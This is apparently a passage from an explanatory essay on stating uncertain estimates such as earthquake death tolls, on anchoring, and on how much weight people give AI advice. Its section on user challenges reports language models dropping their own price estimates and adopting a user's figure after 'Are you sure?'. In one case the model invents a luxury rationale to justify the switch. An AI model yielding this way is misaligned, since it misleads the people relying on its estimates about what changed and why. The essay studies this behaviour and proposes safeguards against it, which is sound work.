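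This small study used fixed emails in a fixed order, so differences in their difficulty may have affected the results. It also tested confidence in a choice of replies, not the range of a quantity. It gives no reason to think either numbers or colours are better in general.

### What survives when someone passes the estimate on

Most AI advice reaches people as plain text or speech, so the adviser usually can't use a chart. Error bars can be given as a range. PAGER's bins work well in writing as a short list of probabilities, though five are probably too many to follow by ear. The colour can be given as the words "red alert", but by themselves they mean only that the median is probably above 1,000, or that the expected economic damage is severe.

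An adviser can also write the dots as a list of equally likely tolls. For the official's earthquake, a list of ten would be 300, 700, 1,200, 1,700, 2,500, 3,600, 5,100, 7,700, 13,000 and 30,000. Two of the ten are above 10,000 and eight are above 1,000, which matches the adviser's probabilities. The list needs no axis and shows that the middle of the range is more likely than its ends. No one has tested whether officials would understand it better than a plain range.

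An estimate also changes as people repeat it. News reports of PAGER's forecasts show several ways this happens:

- Smith's *USGS Predicts Potential Death Toll from Venezuela Earthquake* (2026) gave all four probabilities in the article, but its headline kept only the range of 10,000 to 100,000. PAGER had put the chance of that bin at 42%, so the headline's range was more likely to be wrong than right. The latest count lies below it.
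- The engineering firm Miyamoto International, in *Devastating 7.7 Magnitude Earthquake Strikes Myanmar* (2025), described a "34% probability of up to 100,000 fatalities". The 34% applied to 10,000 to 100,000 deaths. In the same forecast, the chance of any toll up to 100,000 was 78%.
- bno IntelliNews' *Death toll in Myanmar earthquake could hit 10,000 claims US agency* (2025) reduced the forecast to one number and the word "could", with no probability.
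- Malay Mail (2025) reported a 35% chance of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths, without the other 65%.

Language models are starting to use these estimates too. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (2026) describes a system that gives a model PAGER's estimates as background for judging whether posts about an earthquake are plausible. A model that summarises such estimates for an official can leave out a bin as easily as a headline writer can.

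The adviser can't control what others repeat, but it can choose what they are likely to cut. The Lancet researchers put their range in brackets, and the single figure travelled without it. "About 3,000 people have died, with a 90% range of 300 to 30,000" has a similar weakness, because a hurried colleague can stop at the comma and repeat what sounds like a count. If only one sentence will reach the next reader, it is safer to begin with the range:

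"There is a 90% chance that between 300 and 30,000 people have died, with 3,000 as the best guess."

If this sentence is cut at the comma, readers lose the best guess and some will assume the midpoint instead, but they will still know that the toll is very uncertain. The range also has to be wide enough that it probably contains the true toll, so an adviser using PAGER should combine neighbouring bins instead of quoting the most likely one. For Venezuela, "a 75% chance of 1,000 to 100,000 deaths" would have been a better headline than "10,000 to 100,000".

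## How the first number shown pulls later judgment

Putting the range first protects an estimate when somebody shortens it. The order can also affect people who read the whole sentence, because people's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have already considered. Psychologists call this effect anchoring and the earlier number an anchor.

The best-known demonstration comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated it. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

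### Measuring the pull

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, introduced a way to compare anchoring across questions. One group estimates a quantity without any anchor. The researchers then choose a low and a high anchor from that group's answers, at the 15th and 85th percentiles, and show each to a new group. The anchoring index is

(median with high anchor − median with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

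It is 0 if the anchors have no effect and 1 if the estimates move as far apart as the anchors.

In August 2025, the British consultancy BIT, which applies psychology to public policy, asked British and American adults how many babies are born in the United States each day. Few people know the answer, about 9,900, to within a factor of ten. Half first considered whether the answer was above or below 100, and half whether it was above or below 50,000. BIT told them that this anchor was random. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports that, among people without AI help, the median answer was 24,000 higher with the high anchor than with the low one. The anchoring index, which divides this difference by the gap between the anchors, is therefore 24,000 / 49,900, or 0.48.

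For quantities that span powers of ten, the index can make a large effect look small. Suppose officials who first consider a death toll of 300 give a median estimate of 1,500, while those who first consider 30,000 give 6,000. The index is only 0.15, even though one group's estimate is four times the other's. Calculated on a logarithmic scale, the index would be 0.30.

### Where the effect is strong and where it fades

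Anchoring has replicated in large studies. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, put four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions to about 5,000 people in several countries. The anchors shifted the answers to all four, though by less than in the original study. But Klein and colleagues told people whether the true value was above or below the anchor instead of asking them, so the anchor gave them some real information that was reasonable to use.

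The evidence is weaker for numbers plainly unrelated to the question. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would pay a price made from the last two digits of their social security number. Students with higher digits then offered more for wine, a keyboard and other goods. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) rolled dice in front of participants and found no effect. Ioannidis and Offerman (2020) also found none when they used dice to set a price for a bottle of wine. Participants in both dice experiments were selling instead of buying, so the dice may not explain the difference.

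A number that happens to be nearby seems to have little influence on people's estimates. An experiment in 2008 found that people's sales forecasts for a smartphone depended on whether it was named P17 or P97, but a much larger replication found no effect. A page number that an official has just read probably won't affect their estimate of an unknown toll. The risk comes from figures the official has compared with the toll, and an adviser's best guess prompts that comparison.

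### Why it happens

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. If they stop at the first value that seems plausible, wide uncertainty makes the problem worse. An official who finds anything from 300 to 30,000 deaths plausible might stop near 30,000 after starting from 100,000, or near 300 after starting from 50. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) adds that people avoid adjustments that feel extreme. The study used the last digit of participants' phone numbers, which was unrelated to the answer, to vary how extreme an adjustment seemed.

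Another explanation is selective recall. Chapman and Johnson (1999) argue in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* that an anchor makes people think more about the features it shares with the thing being judged and less about those that differ. An official asked whether more than 30,000 people died may think of collapsed apartment blocks, but the same official asked about 300 may think of villages with light roofs.

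People may also treat the number as a clue to the answer. Someone who hears "Is it more than 50,000?" can reasonably suspect that the speaker had a reason for choosing 50,000. This would explain why anchors from dice rolls have less effect than other anchors. But when Chapman and Johnson asked participants about anchors taken from social security numbers, only about a third called them informative. Those participants' answers followed the anchors less closely than the others' did.

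Anchors affect Americans' estimates of the number of births per day more than their estimates of the distance from San Francisco to New York, which they know better. This difference fits both explanations of anchoring, so it doesn't settle which is right. People who adjust too little from the anchor will stop further from the truth when more values seem plausible, and people who treat the anchor as evidence should give it more weight when they know less.

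### Is following an AI adviser a bias?

If an AI adviser knows more than the user, the user should move towards its number. Jason Collins (2025) makes this point in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, where he objects to research that treats such movement as a mistake.

Collins mainly criticizes a 2022 study by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that an AI system was 85% accurate and chose practice examples that matched that figure. In the first experiment's main test, they reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions, which cut its accuracy to 58%. In a second experiment, people with AI help did worse than people working alone when the AI was wrong, but much better when it was right. Collins argues that anyone who gave the AI any weight would do worse when it was wrong, and that the workers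 had been misled about how much weight it deserved. He thinks people more often give good systems too little weight than too much.

To show that a number has a pull beyond the information it contains, an experiment needs at least one of the following:

- *A worthless number.* Participants know that the number tells them nothing, but their estimates still move towards it.
- *A known correct weight.* The researchers know how accurate the person and the adviser are, tell the participants the truth about it, and find that people move further than those accuracies justify.
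- *A change of order.* Everyone receives the same information, but people who see the adviser's number first end up with different answers from people who see it last.

In four experiments on advice from people, psychologists described the advice as useless, but participants still moved towards it. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for any intention to use the advice. This is good evidence that advice can act as an anchor, but it doesn't show how much of the movement towards good advice is a mistake.

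The evidence on AI is less clear. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI system's estimates on screen. In a regression, the AI's number had a weight of 0.44 in the final answer, and the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55. The researchers interpret the 0.44 as anchoring.

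The 0.44 weight on the AI's estimate can't establish a bias, because the AI helped. Without time pressure, the experts' average error was 13.6 percentage points alone and 11.7 with the AI. The weight also may not measure influence accurately. If the experts had never seen the AI's estimates, and had made fresh second judgments about as accurate as the AI's, the same regression could still give the AI a weight approaching 0.5. This is because the first judgments, the second judgments and the AI's estimates would all follow the true percentage, so both the first judgments and the AI's estimates would help predict the second. Experts repeat some of their own errors, so the weight without any influence would be lower than that, but the study had no group that repeated the task without AI to show how much lower.

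The weight on the AI's estimate was 0.74 when that estimate was nearer the truth than the expert's first one, and 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues take the 0.30 as evidence that experts couldn't disregard bad advice, but the experts didn't know which advice was bad, and it is sensible to give some weight to an adviser who is usually helpful. The gap may also be exaggerated. The AI was often nearer the truth because the expert's first estimate was unusually poor, and the expert would probably have improved it on a second look even without the AI.

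Average error fell with the AI's advice, but experts moved to the wrong side of an important 25% threshold slightly more often than they moved to the correct side. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgments, an expert who had first put the sample on the correct side moved to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. In another 29, the expert moved from the wrong side to the correct one after seeing the AI's advice.

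Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues came closer to a proper test in *Who Goes First?* (2022) by varying when veterinary radiologists saw an AI's reading of an X-ray. Those who recorded a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI than those who saw its reading from the start, whether the AI was right or wrong. But the result doesn't show which group was biased, since people who commit first may hold on to their own answer too firmly.

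### Do the remedies work?

Officials who make their own estimate first have a number that the adviser has not influenced. Larrick (2026), in *Including anchors when seeking advice*, notes that a second opinion improves accuracy more than any later one, and that opinions help most when they are independent. But when Fogliato and colleagues tried this remedy with AI, it made people resist good advice as well as bad. Another drawback is that officials may reveal their estimate when they ask for advice. In two experiments with 2,109 people, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, found that those who had thought harder about a decision were more likely to reveal their own view when asking for advice. Officials who estimate first should therefore write the number down and leave it out of their question to the adviser.

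Tversky and Kahneman suggested that the ranges people estimate are too narrow because they start from a best guess and adjust too little in each direction. A reader who sees "3,000" first might also adjust too little from it and treat 30,000 as barely possible. Starting with "between 300 and 30,000" might prevent this, but nobody appears to have tested the two orders against each other, with human or AI advisers. The main argument for putting the range first is still that someone who shortens the sentence is more likely to keep it.

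If anchoring works by making people recall mostly evidence that fits the first number, the adviser should give reasons why the true value could be much higher or much lower. Chapman and Johnson found that prompting people to consider how an item differed from the anchor reduced anchoring, while prompting them to consider similarities had no effect. An adviser who estimates a toll of 3,000 could say that it may be far higher if the worst-hit district has not reported, and far lower if most people were outdoors. Experiments on people support this remedy, but apparently none had an AI supply the arguments. A language model can generate a fluent argument for almost any number, so it should also give the likelihood of each case.

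Researchers have tested whether giving users more time weakens the pull of an AI's prediction. Rastogi and colleagues gave workers between 10 and 25 seconds, and those with more time disagreed more often with the AI's reversed predictions, though Collins notes that the result was barely significant. In the pathology study, a 10-second limit raised the weight experts gave the AI's advice from 0.41 to 0.48. But the limit also made experts working alone less accurate, so relying more on the AI was reasonable. In Rastogi's second experiment, the conditions that made people less likely to follow wrong advice did the same for right advice, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

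An AI can also weaken an anchor from another source. In BIT's experiment, the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups' estimates fell from 24,000 births to 2,000 when people saw advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the index fell from 0.48 to 0.04. Some of this drop may reflect who stayed in the experiment, because 94% of people without AI finished it but only 70% of those shown AI advice did. The number of births is also a published fact that a model can supply, whereas for this morning's earthquake the model would be replacing a random anchor with its own uncertain estimate.

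### When the user's number pulls the model

Advisers can also be anchored by the estimates of the people who consult them. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, found that people asking others for a number include their own estimate in 20% to 50% of cases. Averaging the two opinions then helps less, because they share some of the same errors.

As before, averaging the official's guess of 12,000 deaths with an independent estimate of 3,000 on a logarithmic scale gives 6,000, which is uncertain by a factor of about 5, compared with 10 for each estimate alone. Suppose the official instead asks a model, "I think about 12,000 people have died. What do you think?" The model would have estimated 3,000 on its own, but it moves halfway toward the official's guess and answers 6,000. The official then averages this answer with the original guess and gets about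 8,500, which is uncertain by a factor of about 6. This counts the original guess twice, and the model's answer makes that guess look better supported than it is.

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on 100 questions. In 60 questions, the model first had to say whether the answer was higher or lower than an anchor, such as 2,500 for the number of fjords in Norway. The other 40 began with an irrelevant statement. For example, "The slot machine stopped on 114" came before a question about the weight of a pelican. The researchers repeated most questions 100 times in each condition and counted a question as anchored if the model's answers shifted by a large and statistically significant amount.

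The share of questions that met this standard was lowest for two models that reason before answering, Qwen3 (22%) and DeepSeek-R1 (25%), and highest for a tiny Qwen model (61%). Irrelevant numbers had less effect on the better models. Qwen3 was anchored on 33% of the higher-or-lower questions but only 5% of the others. Huang and colleagues conclude that most models are anchored at least as strongly as people, whose index is usually 0.4 to 0.6. Their results are more favourable to the models than that, since five of the 11 scored below 0.4 and only two above 0.6.

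Simple instructions did little to reduce anchoring. Telling two small models to think carefully slightly increased the share of questions with anchored answers. Having them set their own standard before answering cut that share from 35% to 25% for one model but left the other at about 40%.

A user can also mention a number after the model has answered. Cohen and Hage-Youssef, in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (July 2026), collected more than 350,000 price recommendations for a premium T-shirt from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. When no price was suggested, the models recommended about $64 and $57 on average, respectively. In some runs, the request included a price attributed to someone else, such as an intern or the consulting firm McKinsey. In others, the user gave the suggested price only after the model had answered, and asked whether the model was sure. The table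 shows how often the model recommended exactly the suggested price.

| Model | Suggested price | Mentioned beforehand | After one challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $52 | 23.2% | 99.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $78 | 14.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $100 | 0.1% | 63.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $160 | 0.0% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $47 | 4.9% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $70 | 7.0% | 32.1% |
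| GPT-5.4 Mini | $90 | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $160 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Collins's objection applies here too, because a suggestion from McKinsey may contain information. When the price came beforehand, Claude gave McKinsey's suggestion more weight than an intern's. But after a challenge, Claude adopted the $52 price at least 99% of the time, whoever had suggested it. The same suggestion can't justify both adjusting slightly when it comes early and adopting it outright when it comes late. The wording of the challenge may explain part of the difference, since "Are you sure?" also implies that the user is unhappy with the answer.

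In one conversation, Claude first recommended $48 for a shirt. When told that an intern had suggested $160, it switched to $160 and explained that the shirt belonged in the luxury category. The product description had not changed, and a manager who read only the second answer could not have known that the price came from the intern. Claude accepted $160 in 83% of conversations after up to five challenges.

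Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that a late challenge moved both models more than an early suggestion did. Their figures for GPT-5.4 Mini are less clear, because it often moved close to a suggested price without matching it. When the request mentioned $70 before the model answered, 85% of its answers fell within $2 of that price. When the model answered first, it adopted $70 32% of the time after one challenge and 68% after up to five. Answering first therefore seems to have partly protected this model from the suggested price. Both models were small, and larger ones may behave differently.

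### Recording the adviser's estimate first

An adviser can keep its estimate independent by making it before seeing the user's. A language model reads a whole message at once, so telling it to ignore the official's guess of 12,000 may not work. It is safer for software to remove that guess, send the question to a separate copy of the model, and save that copy's best estimate and range. The adviser can then compare the saved estimate with the official's.

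The software should remove the official's guesses but keep evidence. It should remove "I think about 12,000 people have died", which the official can combine with the adviser's estimate later. It should keep "Hospitals have counted 1,200 bodies", because the adviser's estimate would be worse without that fact. If the official's guess rests on reports that the adviser has not seen, the adviser should ask for the reports.

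The answer should show both numbers separately: "Before considering your figure of 12,000, I estimated 3,000 deaths, with a 90% range of 300 to 30,000." The official can then combine two independent estimates, counting each once. If the adviser combines them, it should say so and give the result as a third number, so that nobody averages in the official's guess a second time.

A saved estimate also lets the official see when the adviser has yielded to pressure. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned its own price after stating it, so making the estimate first is not enough. The adviser should keep the first figure visible and change it only when it can name the new fact or the error that justifies the change. The question "Are you sure?" is a good reason to check the calculation, but it adds no information about the earthquake.

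## How much weight people give to figures from AI

With the guess of 12,000 deaths and the AI adviser's separate estimate of 3,000 side by side, the official still has to settle on one number. Researchers describe the outcome with the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from a person's first estimate to the adviser's that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

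A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the person adopted it completely.

The formula can mislead when the two estimates differ by a large factor. Suppose someone first guesses 1,000, hears 10,000 and settles on 3,000. On a linear scale, this person has moved 2,000 out of a possible 9,000, a weight of 0.22. On a logarithmic scale, the weight is ln 3 / ln 10, or 0.48, so the person has moved almost halfway.

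Calculating the weight from plain numbers also makes it depend on whether the advice is higher or lower than the person's first estimate. Someone who starts at 1,000, is advised 10,000 and settles on 3,162 gives the advice a weight of 0.24. If the first estimate and the advice are swapped, the same final answer gives a weight of 0.76. A researcher could wrongly conclude that people resist high estimates and welcome low ones. On a logarithmic scale, the weight is 0.5 in both cases, because 3,162 is the same factor away from 1,000 and 10,000. The problem nearly disappears when the first estimate and the advice are close together, as they are in most experiments.

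### The weight an estimate deserves

To say that people give an AI too much or too little weight, we need to know the right weight. Suppose that neither the user nor the AI consistently guesses too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. Let σ_user and σ_AI be the standard deviations of their errors on a logarithmic scale. If the user gives the AI a weight of w, the variance of the combined error is

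(1 − w)² × σ_user² + w² × σ_AI²

This is smallest when

w = σ_user² / (σ_user² + σ_AI²)

Two equally accurate estimates therefore deserve a weight of 0.5 each. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) uses the same rule to model how people combine advice, but bases the weights on the errors people *believe* each source has.

Suppose the official knows the region well and has an error of 1.0, so the 90% range runs a factor of about 5 either way from the official's guess. The AI's error is 1.4, or a factor of 10 either way. The AI's figure should therefore get a weight of 1/(1 + 1.96), or 0.34. If the AI understates its error as 0.7, a factor of about 3, an official who believes that error will give the figure a weight of 1/(1 + 0.49), or 0.67. The table shows the results, using the AI's true error in the last column.

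| Weight given to the AI | Final estimate of deaths | True 90% range, either way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the AI) | 12,000 | factor of 5.2 |
| 0.34 (ideal) | 7,500 | factor of 3.8 |
| 0.67 (believes the understated error) | 4,700 | factor of 5.1 |
| 1 (adopts the AI's estimate) | 3,000 | factor of 10 |

The AI's overconfidence removes almost all the benefit of consulting it. In general, giving an adviser twice the ideal weight leaves the user exactly as inaccurate as ignoring the adviser, and any higher weight makes the user less accurate than that. Giving too little weight only loses some of the possible gain in accuracy.

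The ideal weight for the AI's estimate is lower if its errors are correlated with the official's, as they might be if both have read the same news reports. If the correlation is 0.5, the ideal weight is 0.19.

We can't judge from a single outcome whether a user gave an AI's estimate the right weight, because the estimate can help even if it is further from the truth than the user's own. Suppose an official estimates that 12,000 people died, an AI estimates 2,500, and the true number is 6,000. The official is wrong by a factor of 2 and the AI by a factor of 2.4, but the midpoint of their estimates on a logarithmic scale is about 5,500, which is nearly right.

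### How much weight people give one another

In experiments pooled across 129 groups totalling 17,296 participants, people gave advice from other people an average weight of 0.39. The average was 0.48 when the adviser's description suggested good advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.32 when it suggested poor advice. The last two did not differ significantly, so people treated an unknown adviser much like a bad one. The true averages may be slightly lower, because studies that found low weights seem to have gone unpublished.

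When people knew nothing about an adviser's quality, they gave the advice a weight of 0.35 for quantities with a definite answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 0.55 for uncertain or subjective ones, such as future share prices. An earthquake's death toll has features of both, since it has a definite answer that nobody knows yet.

Psychologists often treat any weight below 0.5 as a mistake, reasoning that a random adviser is about as accurate as the person receiving the advice. The mistake usually has little effect on accuracy. If the adviser's and recipient's errors are equal in size and independent, a weight of 0.5 cuts the typical error by 29%, and a weight of 0.39 still cuts it by 28%. Giving too little weight reduces accuracy much more when the adviser is far more accurate than the user, as AI systems increasingly are on many questions.

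### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people reject good advice from machines. In the first of its five studies, 361 people predicted how well business students would do relative to their classmates. One group first saw 15 predictions by a statistical model along with the true results, a second made 15 predictions themselves and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students.

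Across their studies, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen a model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat a human forecaster. They concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) pointed out in *Algorithm appreciation* that the study doesn't show that people distrust algorithms in general, although later writers often cited it as proof of this. Before seeing any results, its participants either preferred the model or were indifferent. Logg and colleagues then measured how far people moved towards identical advice when it was labelled as coming from people or from an algorithm. Both labels were true because the advice was an average of other people's estimates.

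| What people estimated | Weight when labelled as from people | Weight when labelled as from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight from a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Songs' positions in the next week's chart | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How attractive someone would find a possible date | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The researchers also asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through a professional society for the study of judgment, to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the academics expected people to give the algorithm *less* weight.

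People can prefer an algorithm to a human adviser and still give it too little weight. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some people that the advice came from one random participant and others that it came from an algorithm based on 314 participants. People gave the single participant's advice a weight of 0.24 when it should have been about 0.5, and gave the algorithm's advice 0.34 when it should have been almost 1. Even if all 314 participants shared a bias, the person receiving the advice probably shared it too, so that person's own guess would have added almost nothing.

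The two sets of findings may differ because participants in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues had seen the model make mistakes. *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems* (Darrah, Cheung and colleagues) reports two preregistered studies that tested this explanation. Participants saw feedback showing that the algorithm was good but not perfect, which should have produced aversion if this explanation were right. They still discounted the same advice less when they thought an algorithm had produced it.

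The studies could disagree because they measured different things. Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose one forecaster for all predictions. Under that rule, someone whose weight on the model fell from 0.55 to 0.45 might switch from the model's forecasts to their own. A small loss of confidence can therefore change many choices while barely changing the weights. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), people used an imperfect algorithm more when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. An official can always adjust an AI's estimate, so the experiments that measure weights are closer to the official's situation.

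### Three attempts to reconcile the findings

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 people. It proposed that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and preferred humans by 0.50 otherwise. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection but resist it for others, such as therapy and job interviews.

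By this theory, people should be fairly open to an AI's estimate of a death toll or the cost of saving a life. However, results vary widely between studies. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports that 80% of studies meeting both conditions should find an average effect between a preference of 0.14 for humans and one of 0.67 for AI.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 consumers and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion shrank over time, nearly to zero in the most recent years, and was smaller in more realistic studies. A result from 2015 may therefore be a poor guide to people who use a chatbot every day.

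In a third analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people who only judged advice rated AI and human advice about equally, while those who had to decide whether to follow it preferred human advice. This preference was weaker when the decision mattered less to them personally.

People don't always follow the advisers they prefer. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated language models as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisers. But the amount they gave to charity did not differ significantly between those who had talked to a model, a person or nobody. When asked directly, the model gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times.

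None of these three analyses compares the weight people give to AI advice with the weight they ideally should. Aversion and appreciation describe how people treat AI relative to human advisers, and people could give too little or too much weight to both AI and human advice.

### Weights in recent experiments with AI advice

Liu and Sinchaisri had 69 people play a city manager who forecasts figures such as the number of applications for a grant. After making a first forecast, the players saw a number supposedly from their employer's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The researchers had written all the advice beforehand. They calculated the average weight players gave the advice in two ways.

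| Source named on the advice | Pooled weight | Average of individual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The employer's AI ranks first by one method and last by the other. The pooled method fits one weight to all the forecasts, so cases where the advice was far from the first forecast count much more. If someone moves 1 unit towards advice 10 units away and 70 units towards advice 100 units away, the two weights are 0.10 and 0.70, which average 0.40, but the pooled weight is 0.69. With quantities that span powers of ten, a few very large gaps could determine the pooled weight unless the researchers used logarithms.

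The differences between sources could also be due to chance or to the tasks, since each source appeared with only two tasks, in a fixed order. The experiment gives no good evidence that the label mattered.

When the players saw both AI systems' numbers, they gave a weight of 0.37 to the employer's AI, 0.28 to the personal AI and 0.35 to their own forecast. Whether a combined weight of 0.65 for the two systems is too high depends on how much their errors overlap. In the earthquake example, two independent AI estimates, each uncertain by a factor of ten, should get a combined weight of 0.51. If both systems repeated the same underlying estimate, their combined weight should be only 0.34. An official who consults a second AI may easily mistake a repeat of the same evidence for independent confirmation.

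In Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, 400 people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar and then saw advice from GPT-4o. The study varied the recommended number from far too low to far too high. Among people whose first estimate clearly differed from the advice, about 80% of responses moved towards it, 61% moved more than halfway, and 33% adopted it almost completely. Responses tended to cluster close to either the first estimate or the advice.

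An average weight can hide whether people move partway toward the advice or either adopt it or ignore it, and the difference affects accuracy. Suppose the adviser and the user are equally accurate, and the average weight is 0.39. If everyone moves 39% of the way toward the adviser's figure, the typical error falls by 28%. If 39% of people adopt the figure and the rest ignore it, the typical error doesn't fall, because each person still relies on a single estimate and the two estimates are equally good.

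People were also poor at telling good advice from bad. When they saw no warning, they moved towards the AI's number 91% of the time when it was better than their own and 85% of the time when it was worse. Their average error was 45.7% before the advice and 47.0% after it. Bo and colleagues calculate that the average error would have been 29.0% if everyone had always used the better of the two numbers, but nobody could have known every time, from a photograph of a jar, which number was better.

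The researchers tried three ways of making people more careful:

- *A disclaimer.* Telling people to verify the information lowered the average weight, but didn't significantly improve their ability to separate good advice from bad in the jar task. It did help with multiple-choice logic questions, though the result would be less convincing after correction for the number of tests.
- *Highlighting.* Marking the words that the model was least sure of made people less likely to adopt good advice in full (30% of the time, compared with 47%).
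- *Leaving out the answer.* When the AI gave its working but not the final number, people followed bad advice less often, but they also followed good advice less often.

None of these gave people an accurate statement of how far the AI's number might be from the truth, which they need to decide how much weight to give that number.

Disagreement with an AI may also affect how much people change their estimates. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) collected 60,252 pairs of judgments from 377 people. Participants gave the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, and could revise it after an AI said whether the person was more likely to be over or under 21. They changed their estimates most when they had been nearly certain and the AI contradicted them.

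A calculation with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the opposite pattern. If an AI that is right 80% of the time gives the answer "over 21", someone who thought the probability was 50% should raise it by 30 percentage points, to 80%. Someone who thought it was 5% should raise it by only 12 points, to 17%. Being contradicted by the AI may have made people doubt their first look at the photograph. If people react to numbers in the same way, an AI estimate that is far from an official's confident guess could have more influence than it deserves. The evidence on numbers is mixed. The higher pooled weights in the city-manager game suggest that people moved a larger share of the way toward the advice when it was far from their own estimate, but Logg and colleagues found no link between people's first estimates and the weight they gave the advice in the photograph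 experiment.

### When an AI's answer replaces "I don't know"

In the first hours after an earthquake, an official without an adviser might say that nobody knows the death toll. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested what happens to such answers when people can ask an AI. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online and a model that almost always got them wrong.

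In the first experiment, people said "I don't know" to 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. In a repeat of the experiment with wrong answers prepared in advance, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3%. It fell just as sharply when the AI's answer appeared automatically. In the second study, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

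The second study also offered some people 10 cents for a right answer and took away 10 cents for a wrong one. Under that rule, answering pays only for someone more than 50% likely to be right. Average confidence with AI was 73.5 in this group, so if people meant that as a percentage, answering was sensible given what they believed, and their mistake was to believe the AI.

That belief was wrong here, but it may have been reasonable. Chatbots answer most everyday questions correctly, and nobody told the participants that these questions were traps. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried stronger models, including GPT-5.5, which often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The experiments therefore show that people failed to notice when a question was too hard for the AI, but not that people rely on AI too much overall.

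Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimate the accuracy of language models, but this may partly reflect the choice of questions. Their 301 participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers selected questions to cover the whole range of the models' confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A participant who assumed that a model was performing as well as usual would therefore have overestimated its accuracy on these questions.

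A model's usual reliability is a poor guide to how much to trust an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of ten. A model gives the death tolls of a famous past earthquake and of this morning's earthquake in equally fluent sentences. If an official can't tell from the wording that the second figure is much less certain, the adviser has to say so.

### Which findings are about numbers

Only some of these experiments measured how far people move towards a number.

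| Study | What people did | Did it measure weight on a number? |
|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues | Revised estimates and forecasts | Yes, except in one experiment on choices |
| Darrah and colleagues | Revised judgments | Yes |
| Liu and Sinchaisri | Revised forecasts | Yes |
| Bo and colleagues | Revised counts and answers to logic questions | Yes, for the counts |
| Kovach and colleagues | Revised probabilities after an AI's verdict | No, because the AI gave no number |
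| Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) | Chose whose forecasts to use | No |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Answered questions or declined to | No |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Judged whether an AI's answer was right | No |

In the experiments in the first four rows, people gave AI or algorithmic advice an average weight of roughly 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the task and the method of averaging. A weight in this range would be too low for an AI much more accurate than its user and too high for the AI in the earthquake example.

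### What raises or lowers the weight

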